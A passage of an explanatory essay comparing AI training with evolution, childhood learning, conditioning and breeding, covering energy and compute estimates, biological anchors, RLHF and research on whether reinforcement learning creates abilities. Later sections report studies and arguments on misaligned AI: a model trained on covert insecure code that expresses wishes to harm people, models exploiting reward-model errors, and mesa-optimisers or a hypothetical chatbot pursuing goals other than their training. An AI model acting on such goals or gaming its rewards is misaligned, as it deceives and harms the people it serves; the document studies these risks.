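According to the last row, raising one American takes more energy than training GPT-3 did. But most of that energy goes to activities such as driving and heating, which have little to do with learning. The row also slightly understates the models' energy use relative to the person's, because the person's figure includes the fuel that power stations burn, while the models' figures include only the electricity that reaches the data centre. A gas turbine burns two or three units of fuel energy for each unit of electricity it generates.

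### Experiments and copies

Grok 4's 310,000 megawatt-hours cover only the final training run. Companies also do smaller trial runs, generate artificial data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI and, among Chinese developers, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If xAI's share was about a tenth, developing Grok 4 took roughly 3 million megawatt-hours. That is probably too high, because Denain and Wu measured money rather than energy, and chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

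Whether to count the experiments that led to a model depends on the analogy. If training is like a person's lifetime of learning, the experiments correspond to evolution, and a consistent comparison leaves out both or includes the experiments along with some of evolution's failures.

Copying matters even more, because a developer can spread the energy used in one training run across all its users. ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users in June 2026. If a billion people shared a model that took as much energy to train as Grok 4, each user's share would be 0.31 kilowatt-hours, which a brain uses in less than sixteen hours. If experiments raised the total tenfold, each share would still be less than a brain uses in a week. However, developers replace their models every few months, while a person can work for forty years.

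Altman thinks a fair comparison would leave out training and compare the energy a trained model uses to answer a question with the energy a person uses. By that measure, he thinks AI has probably caught up with people in energy efficiency. In 2025 he put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A person's brain uses 0.6 watt-hours in 108 seconds, and the whole body uses that much in 22 seconds.

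So Altman and Wong can both be right. If someone already knows the answer, their brain uses far less energy than the chatbot, but if they would have to think for ten minutes, it uses more. Agents that spend hours on a program use much more energy than a chatbot answering a question, but so does a programmer. However, a brain uses nearly the same 20 watts whether or not the person is working on a question, so passing the question to a chatbot increases the total energy used.

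OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), enough to power 95 million brains at 20 watts each. It divided its computing that year about equally between research and serving users. A single large training run can draw over 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI projects 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest runs of 2030. Sutton hopes for a machine that learns on about 20 watts.

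### Counting evolution on one side only

A child's ancestors used far more energy than the child gets from food. If a hundred billion people lived for thirty years on average and used 100 watts each, they used about 2.6 trillion megawatt-hours in total, more than eight million times as much as Grok 4's training.

But Altman counts this only for the person. Grok 4 was trained on text written by people, who used evolved brains and knowledge built up by earlier generations. If the ancestors who learned to avoid lions count toward a zoologist's total, they also count toward the total for a model trained on the zoologist's books. The same amount is then added to both sides and cancels, leaving a comparison between a training run and a childhood.

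Children inherit the results of evolution through their genes, whereas a network that starts with random weights has to build its own version of them. One could cite this difference in Altman's defense, and it is a good reason to expect a training run to use more energy than a childhood. But the electricity used in training already includes the energy for this rebuilding, so the difference isn't a reason to add the energy used over all of human history to the person's total. Evolution would be a fairer comparison for a system that learned without any human data. AlphaZero comes close in Go, though people still wrote its learning algorithm and gave it the rules.

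We would also have to divide the energy used by past generations among everyone alive today, just as we spread the energy used to train a model over its users. Divided among eight billion people, the energy used over those hundred billion lives comes to about 330 megawatt-hours per person, roughly a quarter of what it took to train GPT-3.

The hundred billion are an odd group to choose, because human brains had nearly reached their present size when our species appeared, so most of the evolution that produced them happened in earlier animals. Including those animals would make the energy total enormous, but most of that energy would have been used for things other than computation. Plants and microbes, which have no neurons, account for most of the energy that living things use. Animals spend most of their energy on moving, digesting food, growing, repairing their bodies and, in some cases,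 keeping warm. In most vertebrates, the brain and spinal cord account for only about 2 to 8% of the body's resting energy use.

### Counting operations

A comparison of computation avoids some of these problems, because it leaves out both the animals' muscles and the wastefulness of the chips. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Training a language model takes about six of them for each weight and each token:

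C ≈ 6ND

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a child's brain performs about as many by the age of ten. On that estimate, the totals are similar even though GPT-3 trained on over two thousand times as many words as a child hears, because its network was much smaller than a brain.

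The figure for the brain is very uncertain. Joe Carlsmith, who reviewed the evidence in 2020, thought that anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second might be enough to match a brain's abilities. Across that range, GPT-3's training corresponds to between five weeks and a thousand years of thinking.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses estimates like these to forecast when "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, will arrive. It considers six hypotheses about how much computation training such a system would take with the methods of 2020. One of them corresponds to the analogy with evolution and another to the analogy with a child's learning.

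Her lifetime anchor assumes that our methods are about as efficient as human learning. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, and at 10¹⁵ operations a second that makes 10²⁴ operations.

Cotra didn't think 10²⁴ would be enough, even if this was the right anchor. Existing systems already needed far more experience than a person gets; AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, had trained for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also start with a better prior, and human-made devices generally cost far more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. She therefore put the median a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷, then raised it to 10²⁸ because companies could already afford the smaller amounts and nobody had built a transformative system.

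Her evolution anchor assumes that our methods are only about as efficient as natural selection, so that training would take as much computation as all the nervous systems in the history of animals. The first neurons appeared very roughly 10¹⁶ seconds ago. For the number of operations per second, she used nematodes, tiny worms with a few hundred neurons each. About 10²¹ of them are alive at any time, and she assumed that each performs 10,000 operations a second:

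10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ worms × 10⁴ operations a second = 10⁴¹ operations

Today's seven or eight billion people roughly match the worms in total computation, but for most of the past there were no people, and Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was tiny. The formula also implies that little of life's energy went into computation. At the human brain's efficiency, 10²⁵ operations a second would take 200 gigawatts, whereas plants and other photosynthesising organisms now store about 100 terawatts, five hundred times as much. Worms' neurons are probably less efficient than ours, but even at a tenth of the efficiency they would use only 2% of that energy.

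### Criticisms of the evolution anchor

Cotra had doubts about this anchor too, and gave it only 10% of the weight in her forecast. It works mainly as an upper bound, because if evolution produced intelligence with 10⁴¹ operations, engineers should be able to do it with fewer.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, questions whether that anchor is an upper bound. Repeating evolution inside a computer would require simulating the world as well as the animals. Using as much computation for the world as for the animals would allow about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for each square metre of the Earth's surface. That is enough to run a detailed video game but not realistic physics, and nobody knows how much detail evolution needs.

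Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, spent about fifteen hours trying to work out the simplest world that could produce intelligent life, then gave up. They point out that critics often confuse how much computation evolution used with how much engineers would need to do something similar. One objection they collected is that evolution may have been unusually lucky on Earth, since nobody would be around to ask the question on planets where it failed. Accounting for this could raise the estimate of the computation needed by up to a million times. In the other direction, Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thinks evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient that the evolution anchor deserves a weight of 3%.

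Ahuja and Schmidt also examined a version of the anchor that starts from energy instead of neurons. Their results fell by four to six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) when they assumed that living things compute as efficiently as a human brain or body, rather than as efficiently as physics allows. Because the results depend so heavily on how energy is converted to computation, we can't learn much from energy about how much computation evolution took.

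Hobbhahn's point is good because selection gets much poorer feedback than gradient descent does. The lucky-planet argument affects only how surprising our own history is, and an engineer who starts with human data doesn't have to repeat that history. The anchor is therefore probably much too high an estimate of what training requires.

### Where training runs stand now

The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. Developers don't always publish these figures, and training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so a company may well have completed a larger one since. The table converts each amount of computation into years of thinking by one brain, assuming a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

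| Training run or anchor | Operations | Years of one brain's computation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 10 |
| Lifetime anchor | 10²⁴ | 32 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 16,000 |
| Lifetime anchor after Cotra's adjustments | 10²⁸ | 320,000 |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10¹⁸ |

This also helps explain the gap in energy. Grok 4's training used 88,000 times as much energy as a brain uses in twenty years. It involved about 800 times as many operations, each using about 110 times as much energy. Only the number of operations relates to how the network learned, because better chips would reduce the energy per operation without changing the training.

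The evolution anchor, 10⁴¹ operations, is 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4. If training computation grew fivefold a year, developers would need about twenty years to close the gap, but growth can't continue that long on anything like current hardware. At Grok 4's energy use per operation, 10⁴¹ operations would take as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun in 40,000 years.

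Developers have built capable models with far less computation than evolution used. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that models could already complete tasks that take people hours and were close to completing a full day's work. The best public models have since passed that mark. If training had to repeat evolution's computation, models trained with so much less should be hardly more capable than worms.

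The lifetime anchor looks much closer, though the unadjusted 10²⁴ was too low. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or twenty lifetimes, and it was still much less reliable than a trained adult at most jobs. Cotra's adjusted figure is harder to judge because it assumes 2020 methods, which have since improved. Alexander cites an estimate that better algorithms make each operation about three times as useful every year. After five years of such gains, Grok 4's training run would be equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations with 2020 methods, ten times her adjusted median. Grok 4 didn't transform the economy, but this is only weak evidence against the lifetime hypothesis, because Cotra's distribution has a long tail of higher values.

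Her overall forecast put transformative AI in the 2050s, which now looks too late. Alexander blames this mainly on her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year when the actual rate was closer to 200%. He also finds that dropping the highest and lowest anchors would barely have changed the forecast. The forecast's error is therefore poor evidence against either anchor, and correcting it wouldn't show that they were right.

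Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's whole approach, partly because he expected new methods to make the old calculations irrelevant. Alexander recounts in *Bio Anchors* that Yudkowsky, when pressed for a comparison, put training somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. Yudkowsky described evolution as blind chance that eventually finds good things, and childhood as an intelligent system that gets as much as it can out of its experience. He expected progress in AI to move training closer to childhood.

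Today's training runs lie between the lifetime and evolution anchors, but much nearer to the lifetime anchor. On a logarithmic scale, Grok 4's training run is less than a sixth of the way from a lifetime to evolution. This doesn't refute the evolution view, which is about what training does for a network, not how much work it takes. A network can acquire abilities that evolution gave to animals without repeating evolution's search, because the people who wrote its training text already had those abilities.

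## Fine-tuning and RLHF: teaching, conditioning or selective breeding

A pre-trained model can continue almost any text, and developers then use much less data to turn it into an assistant. Buckman counts this later training as further evolution, while Karpathy thinks it resembles most of what animals really learn during their lives. Others compare it to schooling, rewarding pigeons or breeding dogs. Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF work differently, so the same comparison may not fit both.

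### Teaching by example

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on ready-made replies, which is close to teaching by worked example. A pupil who watches a teacher do long division doesn't have to invent the method, and a model can likewise learn an answer it would almost never have produced by itself. If a model would give the right answer once in a million attempts, a single demonstration starts to raise that probability. A trainer who could only reward the model's own answers would have to wait about a million attempts for a right one to reward.

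But a pupil can ask why a step is there, and usually needs only a few examples, while developers often use thousands to fine-tune a model. The examples can also come from another model instead of people. In distillation, developers train one model on a stronger model's answers, including its working.

### The RLHF objective

In RLHF, a network called the reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer. Under the usual formula, people are expected to prefer an answer 73% of the time if it scores one point higher than the other, and 88% of the time if it scores two points higher.

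If developers maximised only the score, the model would end up giving the same top-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore usually penalise the model for moving away from where it started:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

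Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x, π₀ is the model before RLHF, r is the score, and E is the average over the model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over those answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

The best possible model under this objective is

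π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof, which rearranges the objective into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change Z, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their scores are 0, 1 and 2. When β is 1, we multiply the probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, then divide each product by their total, 1.98. The table gives the results for this and other values of β.

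| | A (score 0) | B (score 1) | C (score 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| β = 2 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| β close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With β at 1, the objective is 0.40 for the original model and 0.68 for the best one. A model that always gave answer C would get the top score of 2, but the penalty of 2.30 would bring its objective down to −0.30, below the original model's.

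### What RLHF selects

The same arithmetic describes natural selection. If an asexual population is 70% type A, 20% type B and 10% type C, and their numbers of offspring per individual are in the ratio 1 to 2.72 to 7.39, the next generation will be 35% A, 27% B and 37% C. Halving β has the same effect as a second generation of selection. This likeness is closer than the one between gradient descent and Lande's equation, because here several variants exist and the successful ones become more common.

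However, the variants are all answers from one model, and answers don't reproduce. The same weights produce every answer, so an update that changes how often one answer occurs also affects others. For example, training a model to be polite about recipes will probably make it more polite about chemistry.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, show why it matters whether selection acts on agents or answers. They imagine a lineage of identical agents that choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%, and agents that choose wrongly leave no copies. If all the agents always choose the task, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of the agents choose the task and 20% the rule, although each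 agent is then rewarded only 68% of the time, compared with 80% if it always chose the task. Reinforcement learning on one model's answers would instead push the model towards always choosing the task, and the penalty would only limit how far it moved.

The formula for π* is also Bayes's rule, with the original model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Korbak and colleagues therefore prefer to describe RLHF as inference. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also relates RLHF to supervised fine-tuning. Developers could in principle collect the original model's answers, weight each by exp(r/β), and fine-tune the model on them as ordinary examples. The difference between teaching and reinforcement therefore depends more on who produces the answers than on the mathematics.

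### Operant conditioning

Operant conditioning strengthens acts that are followed by rewards. In *Selection by consequences* (1981), Skinner called it "a second kind of selection by consequences", after natural selection. Reinforcement learning on a language model fits his description well. The model produces various answers, and their consequences determine which become more frequent.

In conditioning, a pigeon finds food rewarding because it is hungry, but the score in RLHF is only a number in the update rule. A network with different developers could get the opposite score for the same answer. A pigeon also keeps learning from rewards all its life, while a released model's weights normally stay fixed.

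Skinner wrote in an essay reprinted in *Cumulative Record* that both kinds of selection "must wait upon variation". Evolution could wait for millions of years, but an animal has to build its behaviour within one lifetime. Staddon writes in *Radical Theory* that most researchers in the field had accepted the Darwinian picture of operant learning by the 1970s and then became more interested in where new behaviour comes from. *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* credits Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag with separating the processes that produce variants from those that select among them.

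In a language model, pre-training produces most of the variants. An answer with zero probability in the original model would still have zero probability in π*, however high its score. This raises the question of whether reinforcement learning can give a model any ability it didn't already have.

### Creating abilities or selecting them

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training creates new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model can't, even when both have many attempts.

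The table shows results for a model with 7 billion weights as it trained on competition mathematics. The new problems come from the same collection, but the model hadn't trained on them.

| Problems solved (%) | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
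| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training made the model much more reliable but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve. A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME when it had many attempts. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Training selected from what the base model could already do and lost some of it.

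The base model may have been guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the model's working on the hardest problems. For at least five of seven AIME problems that it rarely solved, they found correct reasoning behind one of its answers. The pattern was also the same for programming tasks, where a lucky guess would have to pass every test.

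With distillation, by contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions beat its base model however many attempts each was given. This fits the comparison with teaching, since the examples supplied methods that the base model had not been producing.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by starting with 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. In a separate experiment, most of the early improvement came from formatting the answer correctly. But over the next 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, and most of that gain came from better reasoning.

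The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues relies on longer training. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites their work as an argument that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that its base model can't, even with extensive sampling.

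The order of training may matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied straight after pre-training improved the success rate on a single attempt and the share of problems solved within 32 attempts. When the model had first been fine-tuned on correct solutions to the same problems, reinforcement learning mainly made it more consistent. The paper suggests the model had less left to discover. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent whose best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best in sixteen.

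These replies are weaker than they look, because 16 and 32 are both small numbers of attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will fail 16 times in a row 85% of the time. Yue and colleagues found that base models often caught up only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

It is also hard to define a new capability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines it as solving a problem that the base model couldn't solve with any number of attempts. But a language model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so by this definition even a model that outputs random tokens already has every capability. The definition should depend instead on whether a model would ever find the answer in practice.

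Selection can change that if it acts repeatedly. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the model gets each right 10% of the time. It will find the whole solution once in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its success at each step to 90%, it will solve the long problem 35% of the time. Skinner taught his rat to use a marble in much the same way, by first rewarding simpler acts. Similarly, no wolf ever had a chihuahua in its litter, but generations of breeding produced one. (Breeders also had new mutations to work with, and a model gets something similar when an update changes which answers it tries.)

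This fits what *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes as the current consensus, that reinforcement learning makes a model more consistent at what it can already do and may produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of its ability. Most of the experiments use small models and short training runs, so they are better evidence about the early effects of reinforcement learning than about its limits. The experiments don't favour the evolution view over the lifetime view, because natural selection and operant conditioning both have to start from existing variation.

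### How little a score conveys

Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is broadening much as pre-training did, but the two differ greatly in how much information they provide. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues estimate that common reinforcement learning methods get about one bit from each scored attempt, even if the attempt is thousands of tokens long, whereas supervised learning gets information from every token. They trained a model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which comes to at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million attempts, which at one bit each would provide less than a thousandth of the information the human genome can carry.

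A pass-or-fail result provides less than one bit of information when success is rare. In a 2025 essay on the inefficiency of reinforcement learning, Patel points out that such a result is most informative when success and failure are equally likely. If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, each result provides only about 0.08 bits on average, because almost all of them are expected failures. Showing the model the correct answer would provide about 6.6 bits.

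Schulman and colleagues reasoned that so little information shouldn't require many adjustable numbers. They tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes a network's weights and trains a small set of additions to them. The smallest version they tried had 3 million adjustable numbers for a model with 8 billion weights, yet the model learned maths from rewards as well as it did when all its weights were trained. With *TinyLoRA*, a method from Meta, a model with 7 billion weights reached 91% on a test of school maths after reinforcement learning adjusted only 13 numbers.

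Thirteen numbers are too few to encode a course in arithmetic, so training them must mostly have redirected abilities that the model already had. This is some of the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can work by selection. But the model was already good at such problems, and Schulman and colleagues avoided models from the same family in some experiments because their pre-training had included material that improved their maths. The one-bit estimate also applies only to a particular class of methods. An agent that learns to predict the effects of its actions can get much more information from each attempt, as an animal presumably does when it explores.

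### Breeding for behaviour

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with domestication because people choose which models have successors. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the comparison to training itself. It argues that developers resemble breeders because they choose both the environment and what counts as success. A breeder can favour traits that natural selection wouldn't, such as being small enough to fit in a teacup.

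In the best-known breeding experiment, Dmitri Belyaev and his colleagues began selecting foxes for tameness in Siberia in 1959. Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* reports that the project had reached 58 generations by early 2017, and describes a fox that wagged its curly tail and jumped into the writer's arms. The first foxes came from fur farms, and some were already calmer around people than others, so the breeders had existing differences to select from.

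RLHF resembles breeding foxes in that trainers judge behaviour without needing to know what produces it. But breeders can only choose which foxes breed, whereas gradient descent changes the network itself, and the essay acknowledges that in this respect training is more like learning in a brain. According to the essay, breeding is also unlikely to be able to put a complicated idea, such as what people would want from an ideal companion, into a dog's genome. Language models can already describe such ideas in detail, though this doesn't guarantee that they will act on them.

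The essay's best argument for breeding over learning is that developers can decide what their training rewards, whereas parents can't simply switch off the pleasure a child may get from hitting a smaller child. But the essay goes too far when it says that developers have complete control. A reward model only approximates what people want, and people disagree about that. In projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, the workers who compared answers agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. A language model may also find answers that score highly because of the reward model's mistakes.

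### Upbringing and character

Parents want their children to become honest people, as well as to give honest answers to particular questions. Developers now have a similar aim for their models. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes it as shaping a model's traits, values and manner. Character training uses the same algorithms as other fine-tuning, so the comparison with upbringing has to depend on how models generalise from what they are taught.

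In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic argue that what a language model learns in fine-tuning carries over to new situations through the character it plays. To predict human writing, a pre-trained model has to represent many kinds of people, including fictional ones, and can continue a story in the voice of any of them. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant. On this account, developers who train a model on an answer should ask what sort of person would give it.

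This would explain some strange results. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user also expressed a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages a program is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious character more probable. When the user asks for insecure code in the training examples, the training doesn't have this broad effect. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully on stage, which encourages acting rather than bullying.

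Operant conditioning can explain part of this, since a pigeon can learn to peck only when a light is on. It doesn't explain why a lesson about code would affect opinions about humanity. Breeding is a closer parallel, because selecting for one trait often changes others, as with the foxes' curly tails. But those links depend on the animals' biology, whereas the link between sabotage and malice comes from human behaviour and the text people write about it.

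Researchers have also found evidence in the networks' internal activity. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strongly controlled this kind of misbehaviour and also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Christina Lu and colleagues found that a pattern associated with the assistant already existed before later training, when it represented helpful human characters. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make their own account look better supported than it is.

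Some developers go further and say that fine-tuning is just conditioning, in the statistical sense of updating probabilities on evidence. Marks and colleagues think this is too strong. They asked a version of Claude to continue a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless probability question and a very harmful request. Although the model was writing the user's words, it gave an 88% probability to the coin result that led to the harmless question and 1% to the other. Across many versions of the test, the pre-trained model usually gave the two results nearly equal probabilities, so later training had affected more than the assistant's lines.

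They also cite conflicting evidence on whether later training adds abilities. In one study, models struggled to learn unfamiliar codes for encrypting text, while in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They still expect training to reuse existing characters where possible, and compare this to evolution adapting the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. But a tennis player who takes up squash also reuses old skills, so reuse doesn't make the process evolutionary.

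Selecting a character isn't much like raising a child either, because a child doesn't begin with thousands of complete personalities for its parents to choose from. The comparison with upbringing is more useful for predicting what a lesson will teach the model than for explaining how the model learns it.

It may also help answer how long good behaviour lasts. Brennan and colleagues use "socialization" to mean an agent learning from human rewards when to complete its task and when to follow a rule. In their model, the agent counts what its environment has rewarded. If it has seen the rule rewarded 90 times and the task 10 times, it needs 80 more rewards for the task, and none for the rule, before it is equally likely to choose either. With ten times as much earlier experience in the same proportions, it needs 800. However, the agent becomes more likely to break the rule long before that point.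 In the first case, ten more rewards for the task raise the probability from 10% to 18%. An agent that forgets old experience changes faster.

Real networks don't keep such counts, but developers often train the same model for both good character and success at tasks. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer training on tasks could produce goals that don't belong to any character the model learned from text. They hadn't noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this kind of training, but they think it could.

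## What evolution's record says about a trained system's goals

Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet hardly anyone wants as many descendants as possible. Some AI researchers take this as a warning that a network trained for one goal may pursue another. This argument depends more than any other about AI on the view that training resembles evolution, and critics have attacked nearly every step of it.

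### Sweets, contraception and red doors

Yudkowsky set out the argument in a 2007 essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*. He asks why people don't simply want to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness. Someone who did would have sex only to conceive, and would give up sweets as soon as they did more harm than good. But nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. Long before any animal could plan ahead, selection had given brains rewards for things that tended to lead to offspring. An animal that likes sugary fruit in autumn puts on fat, survives the winter and breeds in spring, without understanding any of this. Selection on a single criterion had produced what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire", and when our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already had.

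Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, turned this into a general account of machine learning. They call a system an optimiser if it searches among possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser, since it searches for good weights. If it finds a network that also searches, there are two optimisers, and the network's objective may differ from the one the programmers wrote down. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. Making its objective match the training objective is the inner alignment problem. (Alignment in general means getting an AI system to do what its makers intend.)

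Suppose an agent is trained to navigate mazes where every door is red, and earns a reward for each door it reaches. During training, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things do equally well. If the doors are then blue and other objects are red, only the door-seeking agent still goes to the doors. The paper gives evolution as another example, with human brains as the mesa-optimisers. A footnote calls the comparison "an evocative analogy" that won't stand up to intense scrutiny, though it is to some extent proof that such a mismatch can happen.

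Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the research institute Yudkowsky founded, draw a stronger conclusion from the analogy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As *IABIED Book Review* recounts, they imagine two aliens trying to predict what humans will want. One expects people to care only about passing on their genes, and so to eat only nourishing food. The other expects them to like whatever used to go along with fitness, and is proved right when people invent sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. They also imagine a chatbot called Mink, which its developers train to delight users and keep them paying. Once Mink is powerful enough to get the conversations it likes best, those may be strings of gibberish, just as people's favourite foods are not the ones their ancestors ate. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely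 to be aligned with our own", however its developers train it.

This history shows that selecting for something doesn't guarantee a system that wants it. A single example is enough to establish this, and even *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a hostile essay, accepts it. The stronger conclusion that AI developers will fail as evolution did also requires AI training to resemble evolution in whatever respect caused the mismatch. Humans have evolved only once, so we can't work out a failure rate.

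### A billion updates to one

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that AI training doesn't resemble evolution in the way that matters. Evolution is an outer loop that adjusts genes, and within it runs an inner loop in which each brain learns. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the population's genes once. Selection also can't correct an individual who learns to want the wrong thing. It has so little control over what brains learn that it would be surprising if people wanted exactly what selection favours.

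No AI developer runs loops as unequal as these. Pope cites a well-known meta-learning method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner loop as on the outer, and later work that got similar results with almost no inner loop. He also doubted that tuning GPT-4's design had taken as much computation as its final training run. He may have been wrong, since Denain and Wu's estimate implies that OpenAI spends about nine times as much on other research computing as on final runs. But a ratio of nine is still far smaller than a billion, and in this case the extra computation goes to the outer loop.

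One of Pope's readers suggested that reasoning models restore the imbalance, because they can write a very long chain of reasoning before each weight update. The imbalance is still much smaller, though. A model that writes 100,000 tokens takes less than a ten-thousandth as many steps as the brain in Pope's example takes in twenty years. The model also doesn't start from random weights each time, and developers can reward or penalise the reasoning itself.

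Pope's other reply, about the sweets and the contraception, is that a brain learns throughout life, and everyone alive today has done that learning in the modern world. People often describe humans as if they had trained on the savannah and then moved to a world of supermarkets, but Pope treats an ancient hunter and a modern office worker as separate training runs of the same system on different data. If one loves ice cream and the other has never heard of it, that isn't an example of a trained system changing its behaviour in a new environment. The agent in the red-door example is different because it finishes its training before it meets an unfamiliar maze.

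He is right about learned tastes, but not about the inborn rewards behind them. Genes influence how pleasant sweetness is, and selection shaped those genes when sweet things were mostly fruit and honey. That reward now operates in conditions that played no part in its selection. The closest parallel in AI is a reward model scoring answers very unlike the ones it was trained on. (*IABIED Book Review* makes a similar comparison, in which training the reward model corresponds to evolution.) The history of sweets is therefore better evidence that a fixed reward can go wrong in new conditions than that a trained mind will have alien goals.

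In an earlier essay, Pope argued that evolution had no chance of making people want fitness for its own sake. Selection acts only on differences between individuals, and none of our ancestors had the concept of inclusive fitness, so none could have valued it more than the rest. But language models read about human values throughout pre-training. He makes a related point about ice cream in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Our ancestors had no ice cream, so selection couldn't act against a taste for it, whereas developers can penalise a model for behaviour they don't want. That helps only if the unwanted behaviour appears during training and the developers notice it.

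### The sharp left turn

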